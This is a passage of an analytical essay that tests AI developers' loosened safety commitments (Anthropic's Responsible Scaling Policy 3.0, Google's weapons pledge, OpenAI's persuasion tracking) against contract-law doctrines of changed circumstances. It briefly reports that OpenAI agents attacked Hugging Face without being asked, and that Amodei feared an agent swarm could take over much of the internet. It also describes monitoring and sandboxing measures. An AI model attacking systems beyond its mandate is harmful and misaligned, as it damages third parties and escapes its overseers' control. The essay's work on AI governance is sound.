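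These differences would matter if a rival released a model above threshold X with no filters while the developer's own filters, safeguard Y, were half finished. Anthropic's 2023 clause would probably require the developer to wait, because a careless competitor is not an extreme emergency. Under the 2024 footnote, the developer could deploy with no filters if it thought the rival's model posed a serious risk to the world. Under OpenAI's clause, it could deploy with the half-finished filters if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Version 3.0 is stricter than either on biological misuse, because Anthropic keeps its existing protections against it regardless of what rivals do. For a highly capable model with other dangers, the same rival release could leave Anthropic with no duty to delay.

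None of the AI clauses has a fixed notice period, although the developer could easily add one, and none lets an outsider reject a claim that the trigger has occurred. OpenAI took a step towards outside review on 16 November 2026, when it signed agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that they will have access to some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because the finding is unfavourable.

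Such assessors could help check whether OpenAI's safeguards work as well as it claims. They could not easily compare those safeguards with a rival's, because the rival has not given them access and their first assignments concern OpenAI's own models during training and internal use. An exit clause that depends on such a comparison needs someone with access to both companies' safeguards. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's proposal for shared standards leaves open how anyone would enforce the thresholds and what role governments might have.

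## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite tested against the conditions

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pause commitment. Anthropic could amend the policy without anyone's permission, but that does not establish whether it had good reasons to do so. The legal doctrines share enough conditions to form a single test of those reasons.

### Seven questions

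1. Did an exit clause already cover the case? If so, the party should use the clause, and it will struggle to call the event unforeseen.
2. Was there a later event rather than a corrected mistake? Frustration and Article 62 require a later event. German law also helps a party whose assumption was false from the start, but a court then asks what both sides would have agreed had they known.
3. Was the event unforeseen and not an assumed risk? English judges consider what the parties could have foreseen, while under Article 62 what they actually foresaw matters most.
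4. Was the old state of affairs the basis of the promise? One side's private hope does not count. If only one party made the promise, it must have made its assumption public.
5. Did the burden change in kind? The builders in *Davis* lost because their job had become more expensive but was still the same job.
6. Was the change self-induced? The owner of the *Super Servant Two* lost because of how it had divided its own barges among its customers.
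7. Is the release no wider or longer than the change requires? This condition comes from temporary impracticability, necessity and adaptation, since frustration ends the whole contract.

In court, a party that fails one of these conditions usually loses. If a developer judging its own policy fails one, it cannot justify the amendment by changed circumstances, but it may still have another justification, such as that the promise was unwise from the start. In that case, it should state that justification.

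### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Anthropic removed its promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. According to Williams and Freund, the company also stopped prescribing safeguards for models two levels beyond its current ones, and moved the SL4 security standard from its own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. SL4 is the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. A developer that reached it could stop state-level attackers from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

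Anthropic also removed a threshold for AI research. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The rewrite dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy without explanation.

Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, and its ASL-3 protections remain in force. It also kept the officer in charge of the policy, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside review of whether it follows its own procedures.

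The additions mostly concern openness. Anthropic publishes nonbinding goals for its safety work in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress. Every three to six months, it will publish a Risk Report on its public models and any internal models that pose significant additional risk. An outside reviewer must examine a report only if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information readers would need to judge the risk. Anthropic also added Appendix A's duties to delay, which depend on what it knows about its competitors.

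### Whether there was a pause commitment to drop

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, describes the commitment Anthropic gave up as implied and wishes the first policy had not implied it so strongly. He helped METR develop the idea of safety frameworks in 2023 and says a long voluntary pause was never among his main goals. Williams and Freund note that others argue the commitment was stronger than the company now suggests.

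The documents mostly support those others. Version 2.2 expressly required Anthropic to pause training if it could not protect a sufficiently dangerous model from theft. Even the record of past changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes the October 2024 version as maintaining "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

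Karnofsky is right that Anthropic could always revise the policy and that the exit clause in the 2024 footnote made the commitment conditional. But a promise with an exit condition binds until that condition is met, and Anthropic never claimed that it was. The fairest reading is that Anthropic made a real commitment to pause, with two ways out, and that many readers noticed only the commitment.

### The reasons Anthropic gave

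In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, it had found capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected. It had hoped to persuade governments and other companies to act by showing that a model had crossed a threshold. But it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one, which weakened its case.

Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Governments now favoured competitiveness and growth, and discussion of safety had made little progress at the US federal level.

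Third, one company alone might be unable to build the safeguards that the higher levels would require. Anthropic quoted RAND on SL5, the highest security level, which is meant to stop top-priority attempts at theft by the most capable attackers. RAND considers it "currently not possible" and expects that it "will likely require assistance from the national security community".

In the policy itself, Anthropic put most weight on a fourth consideration, a collective action problem. If only the careful developers stopped, careless ones would set the pace of AI development, and those who had stopped would lose their ability to do safety research.

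### The exit clause Anthropic left unused

The exit clause in the 2024 footnote covered the argument about rivals, but Anthropic did not use it and probably had no grounds to. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others continue, "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until the clause applied. His main objection was that staff would have had two incompatible plans, one for safeguards they could build and one for safeguards they could not. He also expected that using the clause would alarm nobody and teach other developers that they could drop such promises when inconvenient. He accepts that waiting would not obviously have been a mistake.

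His point about two plans is practical and fair. His point about bad lessons is less persuasive, because other developers can learn the same lesson from a deletion, as Williams and Freund fear. Deleting the commitment also meant that Anthropic did not have to show that a rival had met the clause's conditions.

Anthropic had already written a footnote about rivals, so its argument about them fails as a claim of changed circumstances, though it may be a good argument for having an exit clause. The footnote did not cover ambiguous tests or unattainable safeguards, so Anthropic's other reasons need separate answers.

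### A later event or an old mistake

The shift in the political climate is the best candidate for a change that came after Anthropic made its commitments. Anthropic adopted its first policy in September 2023, shortly before Britain's first AI safety summit and an American executive order on AI. Karnofsky thinks the prospects for strong regulation looked close to their best around then, and that anyone extending the trend would have expected 2026 to look very different.

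But he also says that this was not why the policy changed when it did. In his account, the rewrite was mainly meant to correct design flaws, and the poor outlook for regulation was not new. He had been pressing for the change since February 2025. In May 2025, Anthropic issued version 2.2, in which it still described the policy as a public commitment.

Under the UNIDROIT Principles, a party must ask for new terms without undue delay, and a year is a long time to keep repeating a promise that no longer fits the circumstances. Karnofsky's account weakens the claim that politics forced the change, though one adviser's opinion does not prove that the company had already decided, and the internal debate may have been slow.

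The flaws he describes are mostly mistakes. Anthropic had based its higher standards on what would make the risk low, without checking whether it could meet them. He also felt enormous pressure inside the company to find models below the thresholds, because crossing one could force a pause. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result, but a rule that rewards a developer for underestimating danger is badly designed.

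The ambiguous thresholds also stem from a mistake. Anthropic had overestimated what the tests could show about a given model, and nothing that happened after 2023 made them less informative. English law would rarely help a party that had made such a mistake, but a German court could adapt the promise.

The public would hardly have agreed to drop the duty to wait just because the tests were unclear. When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway, as it did with ASL-3 in May 2025. A better term in an adapted policy could have made this precaution the rule at every level.

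### What Anthropic expected in 2023

The strongest evidence against Anthropic on foresight is its own account. The company recalled recognising that some later safeguards, such as strong protection against misuse by states, "would likely be difficult or impossible" for it to achieve alone. It had hoped that by then the world would see the danger and governments would help.

Karnofsky similarly recalls that when he promoted safety frameworks, he already thought no company could protect its models from states if very powerful AI arrived soon. He still thought it right to start with an agreed ideal and work out a solution later if regulation did not come. Kolb reads Article 62 to mean that a change the parties actually foresaw cannot release them. Anthropic foresaw that it might not be able to build the safeguards alone, so its third reason fails.

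Anthropic can reply that it foresaw the difficulty but not the lack of help. That is partly true, but its promise in the 2024 footnote to press for regulation shows that by October 2024 it had considered a world without adequate regulation, and it still kept the commitment.

The defence of surprise is stronger for the thresholds. Anthropic knew that testing was immature and said so when it explained the 2024 changes, but that is different from knowing that testing would fail to settle the matter even after a long laboratory trial. Under the approach in *The Sea Angel*, foreseeability is a matter of degree, so the extent of the ambiguity would help Anthropic's case. It would help only a little, because Anthropic chose the thresholds and knew more about the tests than the people it made the promise to.

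The thresholds also come closest to being the basis of the promise. Nobody can follow a rule that begins "if a model exceeds this ability" without a way to tell whether it has, and readers would have assumed there was one as much as Anthropic did. Help from governments was more like a hope. If Anthropic's duty at the higher levels depended on that help, it could have written this into the policy as plainly as it wrote the thresholds, but like the builders in *Davis*, it left the condition out.

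### A burden not yet felt

RAND's finding is strong evidence that some safeguards are beyond any single company, but it concerns SL5. According to Williams and Freund, the standard Anthropic moved out of its own commitments was SL4. SL4 is also roughly what Anthropic now recommends to the industry for models that help create novel biological weapons or automate research. SL4 may also be impracticable for one company, but RAND's finding does not show this.

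Karnofsky supplies some of the missing argument. He understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers at the higher thresholds, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within about two years. He thought the only plausible ways to be ready in time were to pause, perhaps for years, or to restrict the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

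A wait of several years could be a change in kind, like the wartime stoppage in *Metropolitan Water Board v Dick Kerr*, because a company that stops work at the frontier for that long may lose the staff, revenue and knowledge that made its restraint worth anything. But Anthropic had promised to wait until the safeguards were ready, with no limit on how long, so its promise already covered a wait longer than it wanted.

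The burden was also still a prediction when Anthropic restructured the policy. The only advanced level it had implemented was ASL-3, which it said was feasible and had been achieved at reasonable cost, and no model had yet reached the higher levels.

The timing helps Anthropic in one respect, because it was not changing the rules for a case it already knew about, as a developer with a finished model waiting for release would be. Karnofsky argues that a last-minute change would have sent other companies a worse signal, and he is probably right. But changing early meant giving up the promise before anyone knew how long the wait would be, what it would cost, or whether a government would offer help once a dangerous model existed.

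### Anthropic's part in the change

Anthropic did not cause the political shift in Washington, but it chose to build the models that brought the higher thresholds closer. Under the English rule, that choice counts against Anthropic even if it was lawful and sensible.

Anthropic has less control over the speed of the whole industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) accepts that his company's strategy contains a tension. A leading company can pull others towards better practices, which he calls a race to the top, but being ahead "also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi concludes more harshly that Anthropic induces its rivals to race to superintelligence as well as to the top.

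Nobody can measure how much Anthropic sped up its competitors, and some would have raced without it. Anthropic can fairly be said to have caused some of the pressure from rivals but little of the loss of political support. Its own work brought it close to the thresholds.

### More release than the reasons required

Even if all three reasons were good, they would not justify everything that Anthropic removed. A single company can write an affirmative case about a model that does the work of junior researchers. The case might not be convincing, but the company does not need a government's help to write it, and a vague threshold is a reason to explain more. Williams and Freund expect that the Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis, but Anthropic is no longer committed to producing the case. The three reasons also do not explain why Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons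 from its commitments.

Anthropic's removal of the pause commitment is even broader. An argument that SL5 is out of reach would support suspending a security requirement at the level where it applies, but not dropping the duty to hold back a model when Anthropic could build the missing safeguard by itself in three months. The company could have kept the pause commitment for that kind of safeguard and set a date to review the rest.

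Version 3.0 does contain limits, including the ASL-3 protections and the duties to delay in Appendix A. Those duties restore some of the old promise in the circumstances where keeping it would burden Anthropic least.

Five weeks later, in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where Appendix A does not apply, and described the amendments as mostly clarification. Appendix A therefore cannot be read as a complete list of the occasions for a pause. But a party that promises to consider something remains free to decide against it, like the creditor in *Strong v Sheffield*.

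Anthropic could answer that its reasons should be considered together, since it argued that unclear evidence, hostile politics and demanding requirements combined to create a structural problem, even if each was manageable alone. Hungary also asked the International Court of Justice to consider several changes together, and lost. The combination explains why Anthropic wanted a different kind of policy, but it doesn't make the difficulties Anthropic expected unforeseen.

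### GovAI's defence and the critics' best case

Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive after studying it. They defend it in part, arguing that Anthropic had three options when it could not build the safeguards. It could keep the commitment and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment and use the exit clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little to the danger. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why and add other measures. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company will not keep.

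This is a good argument for candour, but a developer is not entitled to be released from a commitment merely because it was unlikely to keep it. As a fourth option, Anthropic could have suspended the parts it considered unattainable, kept the rest, and stated which events would bring the suspended parts back. That would have been as honest as deleting the commitment, and would have left outsiders something to hold the company to later.

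The strongest case against the rewrite starts from the purpose of the pause commitment. People wanted it in case a company with a dangerous model faced commercial pressure and had no help from the government. Anthropic expected such a situation, made the promise anyway, and withdrew it as the situation approached. In the meantime, it benefited from its reputation for restraint. A pause would also have been a credible signal, as Williams and Freund acknowledge. By stopping even though this hurts its business, a company can show that it believes its own warnings, and this might have moved governments to solve the collective action problem. A company will not have that effect by admitting to high risk in a Risk Report and then justifying its decision to go ahead.

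Karnofsky answers that a pause in the present climate would have made Anthropic look deluded and helped its rivals raise money and recruit staff. He does not rule out a pause in other conditions, but he objects to promising one in advance because he doubts that anyone can specify the right conditions. His forecast may be correct, but Anthropic dropped the promise without testing that forecast, and critics can't test theirs either.

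Another of Williams and Freund's criticisms is easier to check. They argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for it in early 2026. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain level.

### Amodei's call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published seven months after the rewrite, Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI was advancing much faster because it increasingly helped to build its own successors. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

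He wanted companies to pace development by taking enough time to make each model safe and letting outside evaluators confirm that they had. He said this did not mean halting training. Anthropic committed to hosting such evaluators without waiting for others, but he thought that common limits on speed would need coordination across the industry and, in some cases, government support. This is consistent with the argument in version 3.0 that one company cannot solve the problem alone.

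Another passage weakens the case for the rewrite. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He thinks today's models can teach them a lot, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists alignment (making a model's behaviour match human intentions), interpretability (understanding how a model works inside) and testing among his proposed uses for that time. If he is right, circumstances have changed since 2023 in a way that makes a pause more useful. That is a reason to keep a pause commitment, which the rewrite did not do.

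Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support and that OpenAI matched the promise on evaluators, so a step by one company can move its rivals. But President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. Anthropic's second reason, the hostile climate, therefore looked sound in September when applied to governments. Its rivals were more willing to listen than the rewrite implied, though perhaps only because of the attack on Hugging Face.

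### The six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*, by Mathur, gives the fullest account. No incident prompted the decision. Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, setting up restricted computing clusters to protect its model weights, and had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. It would also not use any model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable until 14 days after training that model.

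The delay was expensive for Anthropic, which had listed its shares eleven days earlier. Scripps News quotes Amodei on "costly delays" and describes pressure from investors. It also reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models, but KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* and Mathur report only the delay in training, so the pause in releases is uncertain.

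The announcement shows that Anthropic can hold back for safety without waiting for its rivals, but not that it could keep an open-ended pause commitment. Mathur reports that leading American developers are often only a few months apart, with Chinese models generally six to twelve months behind. A company with a three-month lead would lose about half of it in a six-week delay, and a two-year pause would let every competitor pass it.

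The two also differ in what ends them. Anthropic planned the six weeks around work its own staff could do, such as moving training to better-protected computers. A pause until SL5 exists would depend on help from government agencies that might never come. Courts similarly treat a short interruption differently from one with no foreseeable end, because the parties can plan around a short one.

But Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January, according to KTVU. In form, this is very close to the old commitment, under which the model waited until the safeguards were ready, but Anthropic now decides case by case whether to wait and what would satisfy it. A narrower pause commitment, limited to safeguards within the company's own power, therefore seems to have been feasible all along.

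Amodei also made a larger promise. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes companies can build AI safely, but adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this, or why he would notice in time if he were wrong. Without a stated test, nobody outside the company could tell whether it was time to stop. Thezvi also reports that the September promise to give evaluators the same access as employees has not been fully kept, partly because Anthropic and OpenAI want to protect their intellectual property.

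### Whether the old promise should revive

Under the rules on temporary impracticability and necessity, a suspended duty normally revives once the obstacle is gone. Anthropic deleted its commitment instead of suspending it, so only the limited duties in Appendix A will revive automatically, and the company would have to write the commitment again to restore it.

Some conditions have improved since February. Rival leaders have endorsed slower progress, outside evaluators have begun work, and Anthropic and several other companies have signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump to police their own models. None of this lets Anthropic verify what its competitors are doing or get government help with security. Mathur reports that Amodei considers voluntary commitments insufficient, because one company's failure could endanger the public even if all the others behave well. A full revival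 on this evidence would be premature.

It may also become urgent soon. KTVU reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, estimated that its models' ability to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as in 2025, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI. In April, Anthropic wrote that a doubling in the rate of progress, plausibly due in large part to automated research, would qualify a model as highly capable. The two measures differ, and Anthropic has since amended its threshold for automated research. But the models for which the old commitment mattered most now seem much closer than they did in 2023.

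If Congress passed the law Amodei wants, which would block models that cross capability thresholds without matching safeguards, reviving Anthropic's pause commitment would add little. The commitment would be most useful before then, if the main developers made comparable commitments and evaluators with access to all the developers could verify compliance. Anthropic could state now that its commitment will return under those conditions, and that until then it applies to any safeguard the company can build alone.

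Whether Anthropic would accept this depends on what it really objects to. Thezvi wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone who matters. Amodei worries that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. That objection depends on circumstances, because an agreement that those states kept would remove it. His other objections, that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely, would apply even if every developer stopped. If those objections are decisive, no improvement in politics or testing would bring the promise back, and changed circumstances were not the main reason for dropping it.

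## Other revisions put to the same test

Anthropic's version 3.0 did badly on the seven questions, but that means little if every revision does. Four smaller loosenings by three companies provide a check. They range from dropping a ban on weapons work to lengthening the time between tests, so useful questions should not rate them all the same.

### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

In June 2018 Google published a list of AI applications it would not design or deploy. The list covered weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and technologies whose purpose conflicts with international law and human rights. The company called its principles "concrete standards" that would affect its business decisions. Like the example pledge, they were a public promise by one party, though they were not a safety framework because they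 had no capability thresholds.

Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. In its new principles, Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align its work with users' goals, social responsibility, international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, defended the new principles in a blog post quoted by Data Center Dynamics, writing that the technology had evolved rapidly, that there was a global competition for AI leadership, and that democracies should lead in AI. According to Fortune (2025), when the news agency AFP asked about the change, a Google spokesperson pointed to the post, which did not mention the old promises.

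Competition may well have become fiercer after 2018, so Google can point to a later event that was largely outside its control. But its case fails on foresight. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) described the months of controversy that led to the pledge. Thousands of employees had signed a petition against Project Maven, in which Google developed AI for the Pentagon to analyse drone footage, and dozens had resigned. Military demand was therefore the reason for the pledge. Google also listed military work it would still accept, such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue. International rivalry was foreseeable too, since China had announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030.

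Google also never told the public that its promise depended on what others did. It described the principles as its own chosen approach and added that there was "room for many voices in this conversation". The burden of keeping the promise has not changed in kind either. Google can still refuse to build weapons, as it could in 2018, though it may give up more revenue and influence by refusing.

Even a good argument about competition would not justify removing the whole list. To help democracies lead, Google could have allowed weapons work for democratic governments and kept its ban on abusive surveillance. Hassabis and Manyika's argument that democracies need help from capable companies is a reason to think the 2018 promise was unwise. If Google thought so, it should have said openly that it was withdrawing the promise.

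### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) made persuasion one of four risks the company tracked. A model would be rated High if it was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was Medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was High or lower. In one of the document's two worked examples, a model had High persuasion risk, so OpenAI prepared its security for foreign disinformation groups and asked an outside auditor to check the safeguards before launch.

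OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. The framework now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit these criteria but did not say which one it failed. It added that many of the challenges needed society-wide solutions. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead rely on its rules for how models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

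OpenAI did not point to any event that had made persuasion less dangerous. If anything, the danger had grown. In Goldman and Kahn (2025), *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. So OpenAI has to argue that it had misclassified the risk from the start.

That case is reasonable for moderate levels of persuasion. The ability to write a convincing newspaper column probably does not belong in a framework about catastrophes. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn anonymously that persuasion was hard to test before launch and more amorphous than the risk of weapons or cyberattacks. He thought terms of service could deal with it.

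The case is much weaker for a model that could persuade almost anyone to harm their own interests. Thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, could find only one criterion that might exclude persuasion, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or impossible to remedy. He objected that the model might persuade people not to try to undo the harm. Under the German test, the public would hardly have agreed to give up the check on such a model.

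OpenAI also went further with persuasion than its reason required. It listed nuclear and radiological weapons as a "Research Category", an area it keeps studying because it may pose severe risks in future. It explained that much of the necessary expertise is classified, that the material for a bomb is hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. OpenAI did not make persuasion even a Research Category, although it said it would keep studying how persuasive its models are.

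OpenAI's 2023 framework required any team that proposed a change to submit the evidence for and against it to an internal committee. The company's published explanation for dropping persuasion from the framework gives only the arguments in favour.

### Anthropic narrows the list of insiders

Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard is meant to stop certain kinds of attacker from stealing a model's weights. Before May 2025, the only insiders it explicitly left out of its scope were highly sophisticated ones whom a state had compromised, for example through bribes or threats. On 14 May, version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so the standard no longer had to stop a skilled employee who acted alone or for a criminal gang. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections.

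Anthropic calls this "a minor revision" on its policy page and refers readers to the changelog for details. The notice describes the new scope but does not explain why Anthropic narrowed it. Without a stated reason, readers cannot judge whether an event was unforeseen or whether the burden changed in kind.

Anthropic had foreseen the danger from insiders. In October 2024 it published non-binding plans for ASL-3 that included a programme against insider threats, limits on what each employee could access, and an end to permanent high-level access to model weights. It may have carried out some or all of these plans, but under version 2.2 it could meet the ASL-3 standard even if these measures did not stop a sophisticated insider.

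The timing of the change is a bigger problem than its size. Halliburton could not apply a new arbitration rule to a dispute it already knew about, and Anthropic changed its standard just before first applying it. This objection applies less to Version 3.0, because Anthropic published it before any model had reached the higher levels.

Judged by the notice alone, which gives no reason, the change fails the test. A good explanation could alter that result, and there is a plausible one. A company may be unable to stop a skilled employee whose job requires access to the weights, and admitting this is more honest than claiming to meet a standard it can't meet. The change was also narrow, since it left the protections against outside attackers in place. But it was up to Anthropic to make this argument and to say when the standard would cover these insiders again.

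### From three months to six between evaluations

The oldest of the four changes does best on this test. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, effective 15 October 2024, lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six after one round finished three days late. Anthropic said the extra days had let its teams improve elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. It wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests.

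This revision corrected a mistake, and some evidence supported the change. Anthropic had assumed that three months was enough for good tests, but a year's experience suggested otherwise. In the same review, Anthropic admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Readers of the policy wanted tests that would find a dangerous ability, so they might well have accepted a longer interval in return for better tests. Anthropic also stated its reason and did not use the new interval to excuse the late round of testing.

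Anthropic's reason supports some extension, but not clearly one this long. The company decided how many people worked on the tests, so the rush was partly its own doing. Doubling the interval from three months to six meant that a dangerous ability could go unnoticed for up to three months longer. Four months might have been enough, or Anthropic could have kept the quick tests at three months and run only the slow ones every six.

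A smaller change from the same review passes the test more easily. The first policy mentioned a "6x scaling buffer", a safety margin meant to ensure that tests gave warning before a much larger model became dangerous. Anthropic found that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence. In one domain it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead, and it amended the policy to note this. More staff or time would not help much if no method exists. Anthropic also accepted that it might need quantitative predictions later.

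### OpenAI's stricter rules after the Hugging Face breach

On 18 August 2026, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said it would revise its framework to hold itself to stricter requirements. According to Axios, it stressed that the new measures were part of a broader tightening as models grew more capable, not simply a reaction to the breach.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes changes the company had already made. It isolated code written by its models more strictly and cut risky workloads off from the internet. It also extended its monitoring, previously concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous, to all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations that involve tools, for models above a certain level of ability. When the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff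 are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

OpenAI can do this without being released from any commitment, because a developer that monitors more than it promised is still keeping its promise. Similarly, the ferry operator can add a crossing without asking the village. OpenAI could have foreseen the danger years earlier, but foresight counts only against a party that wants to do less, because that party accepted the risk. A developer does need a release if a stricter rule breaks a promise to someone else, such as a customer with a contract for access to a model.

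Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI was following an existing commitment rather than revising it.

OpenAI's written framework has not kept up with its practice. In April 2025 the company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It rated Astra Critical on 1 September 2026 under the old text, and CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company gave a second model the same rating on 5 November. By then it had stricter rules in practice. OpenAI says it believes frontier training should take place without live internet access, and that a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. But outsiders will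 find it easier to hold OpenAI to these rules once they are in the framework.

### Why a mixed rewrite has to be judged part by part

When OpenAI does replace the text, some duties may become stricter and others looser. An old duty has been loosened, and the change needs a reason, if a developer could follow the new text fully and still break that duty. For example, the current framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. If the new one only required OpenAI to slow down, it would loosen that duty even if its monitoring rules were much stricter.

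The April 2025 rewrite was mixed in this way. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Ailabwatch judged the new version totally inadequate but clearly better than the old one, partly because it paid more attention to the danger from misaligned models inside the company. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that he was glad to see an update. He also criticised it, as Goldman and Kahn report, for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, meaning models trained further for a particular use.

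Some revisions change little even though they appear to loosen a commitment. OpenAI's old framework barred it from deploying a model above medium risk, while the new one allows it to deploy a model with High capability if the safeguards are sufficient. Because the old rule also measured risk after safeguards, Thezvi concluded that the practical rule was much the same, though he doubted that the safeguards would work.

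A company that wants its revisions judged as a whole has to show that the gains depend on the losses. Limited staff time can be a good reason for a trade, since moving safety staff from persuasion risks to biological weapons risks might make the public safer overall. But OpenAI could have separated self-improvement from its other autonomy risks, as it did in April 2025, and still tracked persuasion. In *RTI v MUR Shipping*, MUR did not have to accept euros in place of dollars, and the people protected by one safeguard have at least as good a reason to object when a developer offers them a different one.

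### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute's index suggests that these loosened commitments are part of a wider pattern. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, despite its retreat from its pause commitment.

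Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They relied mainly on public policies, research and company disclosures, along with the institute's survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey. This matters for their own grades but hardly affects the finding about retreats, because all four companies named in that finding did respond.

The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral complained that the method penalises developers that publish their models for others to adapt. A sceptic may therefore discount the grades. The finding about pause commitments is easier to check, because anyone can compare the old and new policies. But counting retreats treats a well-explained correction the same as a promise that a company dropped because it was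 inconvenient.

### The results compared

| Revision | Old text | New text | Stated reason | What decided it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2025 | No AI for weapons or abusive surveillance | Oversight, due diligence and respect for international law | Global competition, and democracies should lead | Foresight, since military demand prompted the pledge | Fails |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion tracked, with limits on deployment and development | Persuasion handled outside the framework | Does not fit the new criteria | Whether it was a mistake, and how much the mistake justified | Reasonable for moderate persuasion, fails for the most dangerous level |
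| Anthropic, May 2025 | Only highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders excluded | All sophisticated or state-compromised insiders excluded | None in the notice | No event or mistake identified | Fails unless Anthropic supplies a reason |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Evaluations every three months | Every six months | Rushed tests are worse | A mistake that experience revealed | Mostly passes, though the extension was long |
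| OpenAI, August 2026 | Framework of April 2025 | Stricter practices, new text still to come | More capable models and the Hugging Face breach | It asks to do more, not less | No release needed |

The most useful question for telling the four loosenings apart was whether the company could point to a later event or a corrected mistake. Anthropic could do so for the evaluation interval but did not do so in its notice about insiders, and OpenAI could do so for only part of what it removed. Google named a later event but failed the test because military demand was already plain when it made its promise. The questions about exit clauses and about whether the burden had changed in kind did not separate the four, because none of the three companies relied on an exit clause or showed such a change.

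## Whether the conditions can work without a counterparty or a court

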